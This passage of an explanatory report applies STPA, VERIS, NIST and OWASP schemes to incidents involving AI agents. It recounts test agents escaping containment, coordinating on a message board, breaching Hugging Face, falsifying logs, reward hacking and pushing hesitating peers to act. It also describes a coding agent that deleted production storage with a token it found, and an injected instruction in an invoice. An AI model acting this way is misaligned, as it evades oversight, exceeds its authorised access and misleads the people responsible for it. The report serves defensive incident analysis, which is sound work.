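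| A dishonest buyer tells the AI agent to pay a friend's account | The controller above sends an unsafe command |
| The model takes the account number from the wrong line of a genuine invoice | The information is correct but the AI agent's reading of it is not |
| Training has produced a model that clears invoices as fast as possible and skips the comparison with the vendor database | The way the AI agent chooses commands is flawed |
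| The AI agent sends the right account number and the payment system writes a different one into the bank's file | The command is safe but its execution is not |

The last row resembles the software fault in the payroll office. The AI agent gave no unsafe command there, but STPA includes such cases because the hazard is the same.

A single control covers all five explanations by blocking payment until the account number matches one that somebody has confirmed with the supplier by telephone. The explanations still help in deciding where to put that control. It will miss the buyer's own fraud if the buyer makes the call, and it will miss an error the payment system makes in writing the bank's file if the system checks the number before that step.

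Nobody had to decide beforehand whether the AI agent was a threat source or an asset. The agent is a manipulated asset if the outsider's hidden line caused the payment, and a threat source if the cause was a goal acquired in training. The unsafe payment order is the same in both cases, so the company can install the control while its staff still disagree about the cause. After a real loss, the company would have to settle the question to know whether to call the police or have the model retrained.

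### What analysts have found in AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in an office calendar and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The AI agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

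The analysis starts with everyone who has a stake in the calendar, including people who attend meetings but never use the AI agent. Doshi and colleagues list what each of them values and define a loss for each value. Because the user values privacy, emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it. The other attendees value prompt notice of changes, so every change must lead to a prompt notice to all of them. A team looking only for attacks might have found the privacy problem, but would have had little reason to consider an email that the AI agent fails to send.

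Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the model could enforce, such as blocking private data from the email tool. They tested the rules on a formal model of the system, using a program that tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the AI agent could still reschedule meetings. These are early results from a formal model rather than a working product, and the rules depend on tools labelling their data correctly, so they would fail if the calendar labelled the appointment "public".

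Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined an AI coding agent at an imaginary AI developer, based on real developers' public documents. Their diagram has a safety and security team at the top, followed by a software engineer, the AI agent and the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the team's decision procedure is too slow or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

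Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because it lies in how long people and monitoring systems take to respond. Carlucci and colleagues make this point about model tests, not threat lists. The nearest entry on OWASP's list is T10, which covers overwhelmed human reviewers, but a slow approval procedure can cause delays even when reviewers are not overwhelmed.

They also used a companion method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), to look for harm that builds up through normal work without any unsafe command. For example, a reviewer who reads the AI agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. When the company upgrades the model, its monitoring may still be set for the old one. A review of published safety frameworks found a named authority for expanding the use of an AI system before an audit but none for restricting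 it, though an authority to restrict use may exist without appearing in public documents. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice.

Two other applications found problems that need no attacker. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Only the tampering requires an adversary. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas applied STPA-Sec to an AI decision-support system and identified outputs that bypass validation and feedback that arrives too late.

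Such findings address a complaint from SEI (2026), a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University. According to its slides on STPA-Sec, red teams that test generative AI concentrate on attacking the model rather than the whole system, and don't connect their results to real-world harm. An STPA analyst can't easily leave out the connection to harm, because every unsafe control action has to trace back to a loss.

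### How much work it takes

The number of entries grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 commands, which can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At ten minutes each, the loss scenarios alone would take one analyst about 53 hours.

Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which covers a system where language models call other software, reports that the models worked effectively through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them. They caution that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider, so the results are candidates rather than a complete list.

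Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods and finds everything they find and more. Some of the comparisons they rely on come from workshops devoted to STPA. The comparisons are also with other hazard analyses, such as fault trees, and answering OWASP's six questions surely takes less time than writing 320 scenarios.

Skilled analysts can also do STPA badly. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe an audit of a government-funded analysis of an important information system. The analysis had disappointed its sponsor even though the team was very talented. Thomas and Young recommend checking such work against SAE J3307, a standard for STPA.

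### Limits, and the defenders' replies

A company with 320 scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first. STPA doesn't estimate how often scenarios occur, so it can't produce the expected annual losses that FAIR calculates. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because the necessary data isn't public and invented numbers would look more reliable than they are.

Leveson and Thomas reply that every scenario traces back to a loss, so the company can start with the scenarios that threaten its largest losses. They also object to failure probabilities in principle, arguing that these assume random events, whereas software and people don't behave randomly. The objection is weaker for language models because their output varies from run to run, so repeated trials can give a rate of misreadings. The company can reasonably use STPA to find scenarios and FAIR to estimate the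 financial loss from those with events it can count.

The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams from the same sources and find different hazards. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about who commands whom usually matter little, because if an analyst labels a command as feedback, the effects of its absence or delay will still come up in the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) adds a formal structure for scenarios that helps reviewers find gaps. These replies are convincing when an arrow has the wrong label, but less convincing when the analyst has left an arrow out.

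A diagram of commands also shows little about where information came from. The purchasing AI agent's email containing a competitor's price, for example, was a permitted command that did harm only because of where the price came from. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) cites a comparison on self-driving vehicles in which STPA-Sec was strong on social and organisational causes, while a rival method, CHASSIS, covered information flows and what attackers might do. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) adds data flows to STPA-Sec, and the privacy labels that Doshi and colleagues propose serve a similar purpose for AI agents.

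The most serious gap is that the analysis can miss what an AI agent does outside the command structure in the diagram. Before the PocketOS deletion, a diagram of the AI agent's work in the test environment would probably have shown no line to the production storage, because that storage was not part of its task. An analyst who checked every command in that diagram would have missed the delete command that the agent sent with a token it had found.

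Leveson and Thomas answer the general point by saying that a control structure "does not assume obedience". An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, and the analyst has to consider how each party might depart from what the others expect. The last step also includes cases where a process responds as if its controller had sent a command when the controller had not. If the PocketOS diagram had included the production storage and the people who normally manage it, this step could have led the analyst to ask who else could delete the storage, and so to find the token. The step would not have helped if the diagram had stopped at the test environment. An analyst should therefore draw everything that credentials within the AI agent's reach can control, even if the agent's job requires only a small part of it.

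Drawing the diagram is harder still when there is no clear chain of command. Barrett and colleagues worked through the case of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, but their framework covers only a simple control loop. They leave systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves and systems with no single controller for later work. The purchasing AI agent, which works alone under one buyer, is close to the simple case, unlike a large group of AI agents that message one another.

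## One incident under every scheme: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that were messaging one another broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of how well its models can attack software. Both companies have published accounts, and outside investigators have read the agents' messages and reasoning. This incident is a good one to classify under several schemes because the evidence is much fuller than for the PocketOS deletion or the Medicare intrusion.

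### From a test to an intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an AI agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible.

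OpenAI meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet. Containment failed because the agents could all reach the same internal service, which had undiscovered flaws that let them out.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model with its cyber filters off. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

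Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the company's later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

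OpenAI had signs of trouble well before this. In late May, one of its teams saw an AI agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The leaders of that response were not aware of the board or its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents built a new message board.

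Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the AI agents out on 13 July. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model powered it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on 19 July led to an investigation that uncovered Hugging Face's credentials among the AI agents' files on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

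These conditions were unlike those in an ordinary office. The AI agents' task was to attack software, many had far larger budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. OpenAI has since measured how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product. The result favours OpenAI's own product, and both versions of the test involved hacking. A company can't use the incident or the experiments to estimate how often its purchasing AI agent would do anything similar.

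### The four parts, filled in twice

The four-part description gives a different record depending on which company fills it in:

| Part | OpenAI's record | Hugging Face's record |
|---|---|---|
| Threat source | Its own AI agents | Another company's AI agents |
| Vulnerability | Flaws in a shared service; alarms that did not lead anyone to stop the test | Flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets; access keys that users had left in public |
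| Action | Contacting one another, leaving the test and taking over research systems | Breaking in and copying credentials, code and data |
| Asset | Research systems, test results and the models themselves | Production systems, credentials, private code and customers' datasets |

In OpenAI's record, the AI agents are both a threat source and an asset, because they did the damage and ran on models that OpenAI had paid to build. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model, so it lost an asset as well as having to contain a threat. In Hugging Face's record, the same agents are only an external threat source. The two records are consistent because the agents had value to OpenAI but none to Hugging Face.

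The companies also had different options for dealing with the threat source. OpenAI could stop the AI agents, read their reasoning and retrain the model, whereas Hugging Face could only keep them out. It did so by fixing the flaws and replacing the stolen credentials before it knew whose AI agents they were.

Inside OpenAI, one AI agent could also steer another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists AI agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one example, an AI agent paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. If the incident is described as a chain of steps, the hesitating AI agent is the asset when it reads that message and becomes the source if it then runs the code. This works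 like a prompt injection, except that the text came from another of OpenAI's own AI agents rather than an outsider.

### Six schemes, two records

The next table classifies both records under six schemes. The classifications are this report's own, and neither the companies nor the schemes' publishers have endorsed them. "Clear" means a category fits as written, "forced" means the entry stretches a category, and "missing" means the scheme has no suitable category.

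| Scheme | OpenAI's record | Hugging Face's record |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30, source | Forced: structural | Forced: structural |
| VERIS, actor | Forced: internal, a category for staff | Clear: external |
| VERIS, motive | Missing: only "Other" is left | Missing: only "Other" is left |
| VERIS, action | Clear: misuse, then hacking | Clear: hacking |
| VERIS, asset and attribute | Clear: research servers; confidentiality, integrity and availability | Clear: production servers; confidentiality and integrity |
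| Insider definition | Clear: authorised access, then harm | Missing: the AI agents had no authorised access |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Clear: ASI10, rogue agents | Missing: the list is about an organisation's own AI agents |
| Layered Attack Surface Model | Forced: coordination layer, later session | Forced: tool layer; no time class fits |
| STPA, unsafe control action | Clear: staff do not order the test to stop | Clear: the platform runs commands from an uploaded dataset |

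The clear entries mostly describe what the AI agents did and what they reached. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its moves were familiar. OpenAI's record starts with misuse because the AI agents wrote to the first message board with a credential that OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to break in. Hacking requires intent, which was a guess in the Medicare case, but here the AI agents described the access as unauthorised in some of their reasoning before they went ahead.

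Neither NIST's adversarial nor its structural type of threat source fits the attack well. On 16 July, an assessor at Hugging Face would reasonably have classed the source as adversarial, assuming that somebody was directing the attack, and the company did report it to the police. Five days later it turned out that nobody was directing it, which makes the source structural under NIST's scheme. The assessor would then stop rating the attacker's capability and targeting, even though the attack itself had not changed and Hugging Face needs those ratings to prepare for the next such attack.

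Under VERIS, the actor clearly belongs in the broad category "external", but it is less clear who the actor is. An analyst could consider "partner", because OpenAI was also a customer of Hugging Face, but the AI agents got in with other users' credentials, not through OpenAI's own account. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the US computer crime statute, and compares the incident to the Morris Worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. On that view, OpenAI is the actor. The comparison is imperfect, because the worm's author wrote it to spread from machine to machine, whereas OpenAI had told its AI agents to use one specified weakness in one target. VERIS would leave out OpenAI's part if it was only a contributory error, and whether it was depends on how an analyst judges the decision to let the test continue after the June alarm.

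If each company submitted a VERIS record, the database would gain two incidents, one with an internal actor and one with an external actor. A reader of the annual totals could not tell that the same AI agents were behind both unless somebody linked the entries.

OWASP's ASI10 fits OpenAI's side of the incident well, because the AI agents went far outside their task and looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions. Chu's layered model is harder to apply. Its coordination layer fits the message board, but its "later session" label fits only the notes that outlasted the AI agent that wrote them, not the many messages that took effect within minutes. Its "agentic insider threat" covers only AI agents that behave correctly in tests, and these agents did not.

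An analyst can fill in the STPA entries without deciding on a motive. The most useful entry for OpenAI is that on 27 June the human responders did not give the command to stop the test. But an analyst diagramming the test in June would probably have left out Hugging Face. The PocketOS diagram would have had the same gap, and the remedy in both cases is to include everything the AI agents could reach.

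### Motive

Hugging Face's timeline treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's technical report also describes the AI agents as looking for solutions online, and calls this reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was aimed more at finding out how the automatic scorer worked than at getting solutions.

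The disagreement probably comes from the evidence each had. Hugging Face worked from recorded commands, and an AI agent looking for solutions sends much the same commands as one looking for clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' messages and reasoning. According to these, the AI agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the AI agents could have submitted the flags they had, and the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

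Whichever account is right, the impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI could remove such tasks, or let an agent report without penalty that a task is impossible.

VERIS does not list a motive that matches the group's aim of getting past the scorer, and a single entry would hide the difference between the group's motive and those of its members. Many AI agents joined the attack because it would help the others, although they had recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Reward hacking explains the group's aim better than it explains why an AI agent ended its own run to tell the others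 what had happened.

Statements about malice don't settle the entry either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who sees "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, a judgement about the company rather than its models. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the models were not malicious and acted only to solve the evaluation problem. Both statements could be true even if every step of the attack was deliberate.

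The AI agents produced their reasoning before they acted, so it is better evidence than the PocketOS "confession", which came afterwards. But Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that the summaries may be too charitable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of the AI agents' own actions, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

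The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to investigate which motives drove serious incidents and how those motives arose in training. Wijk and colleagues covered only the motives, because the origin of the behaviour was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI looked into the training and found that models had earned rewards for getting round restrictions, and that this became more common as training went on.

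### One AI agent, 700, or one model

In its first statement, Hugging Face described a single "autonomous agent framework" running across many short-lived sandboxes. Its later timeline refers to "the agent" and reconstructs about 17,600 actions. For the same attack, OpenAI names two models, and Wijk and colleagues count about 700 AI agents.

In incident statistics, the attack should count as one incident, because one campaign hit one company. In FAIR's terms, it is a single threat event with a large loss. An analyst who entered 700 events would make attacks by AI agents look far more frequent than they are.

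The number of copies matters when judging a model. Of the 533 AI agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Some of that agreement came from influence, because the agents were reading the same messages, so the figure is weaker evidence than it first appears that copies of a model fail together, as ten purchasing AI agents might. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of AI agents, most of which never used the board. The agents shared a model but did not all behave alike, because much depended on the task and on how long each agent could work.

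To stop the attack, OpenAI would have had to deal not only with the AI agents and models but also stop the test, close the shared service and delete what the agents had stored there. Early on 12 July, for unknown reasons, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights at OpenAI. Shutting down the research model a day earlier would not have prevented that.

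### Whose weakness

The AI agents used weaknesses that belonged to at least five parties. JFrog makes the software behind OpenAI's shared service, and in its release notes it credits OpenAI with finding eight numbered vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had given many AI agents the same credential and had let the test continue after an alarm. Hugging Face had flaws in its dataset processing. Some of its users had left access keys where anyone could find them. A customer of the cloud provider Modal was running an application that required no login, and the AI agents used it as a base for the attack.

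A sensible rule is to record each weakness under the organisation that can correct it. Hugging Face would then list the weaknesses in its dataset software, and OpenAI would list the shared credential and the decision not to stop the test. NIST's definition of vulnerability covers that decision because it includes weaknesses in procedures, but the CVE catalogue has no number for it. VERIS has no main category for weaknesses alongside actor, action, asset and attribute. It does have fields for a CVE number and a failed control, so an analyst could record the decision as a failed control. JFrog's flaws belong first in JFrog's records, but OpenAI should list them too because it chose to let the AI agents reach the service.

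The models' tendency to get round restrictions, learned in training, has a different place in each company's record. It is a weakness for OpenAI, which can try to train it away. For Hugging Face it is a property of the threat source, and the company can only build defences that take it into account.

If each record begins with the first step the company could have prevented or detected, the two also start at different times. Hugging Face's starts around 10 July, when the AI agents began testing its users' keys, and OpenAI's starts in late May, when its staff saw the message board. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach.
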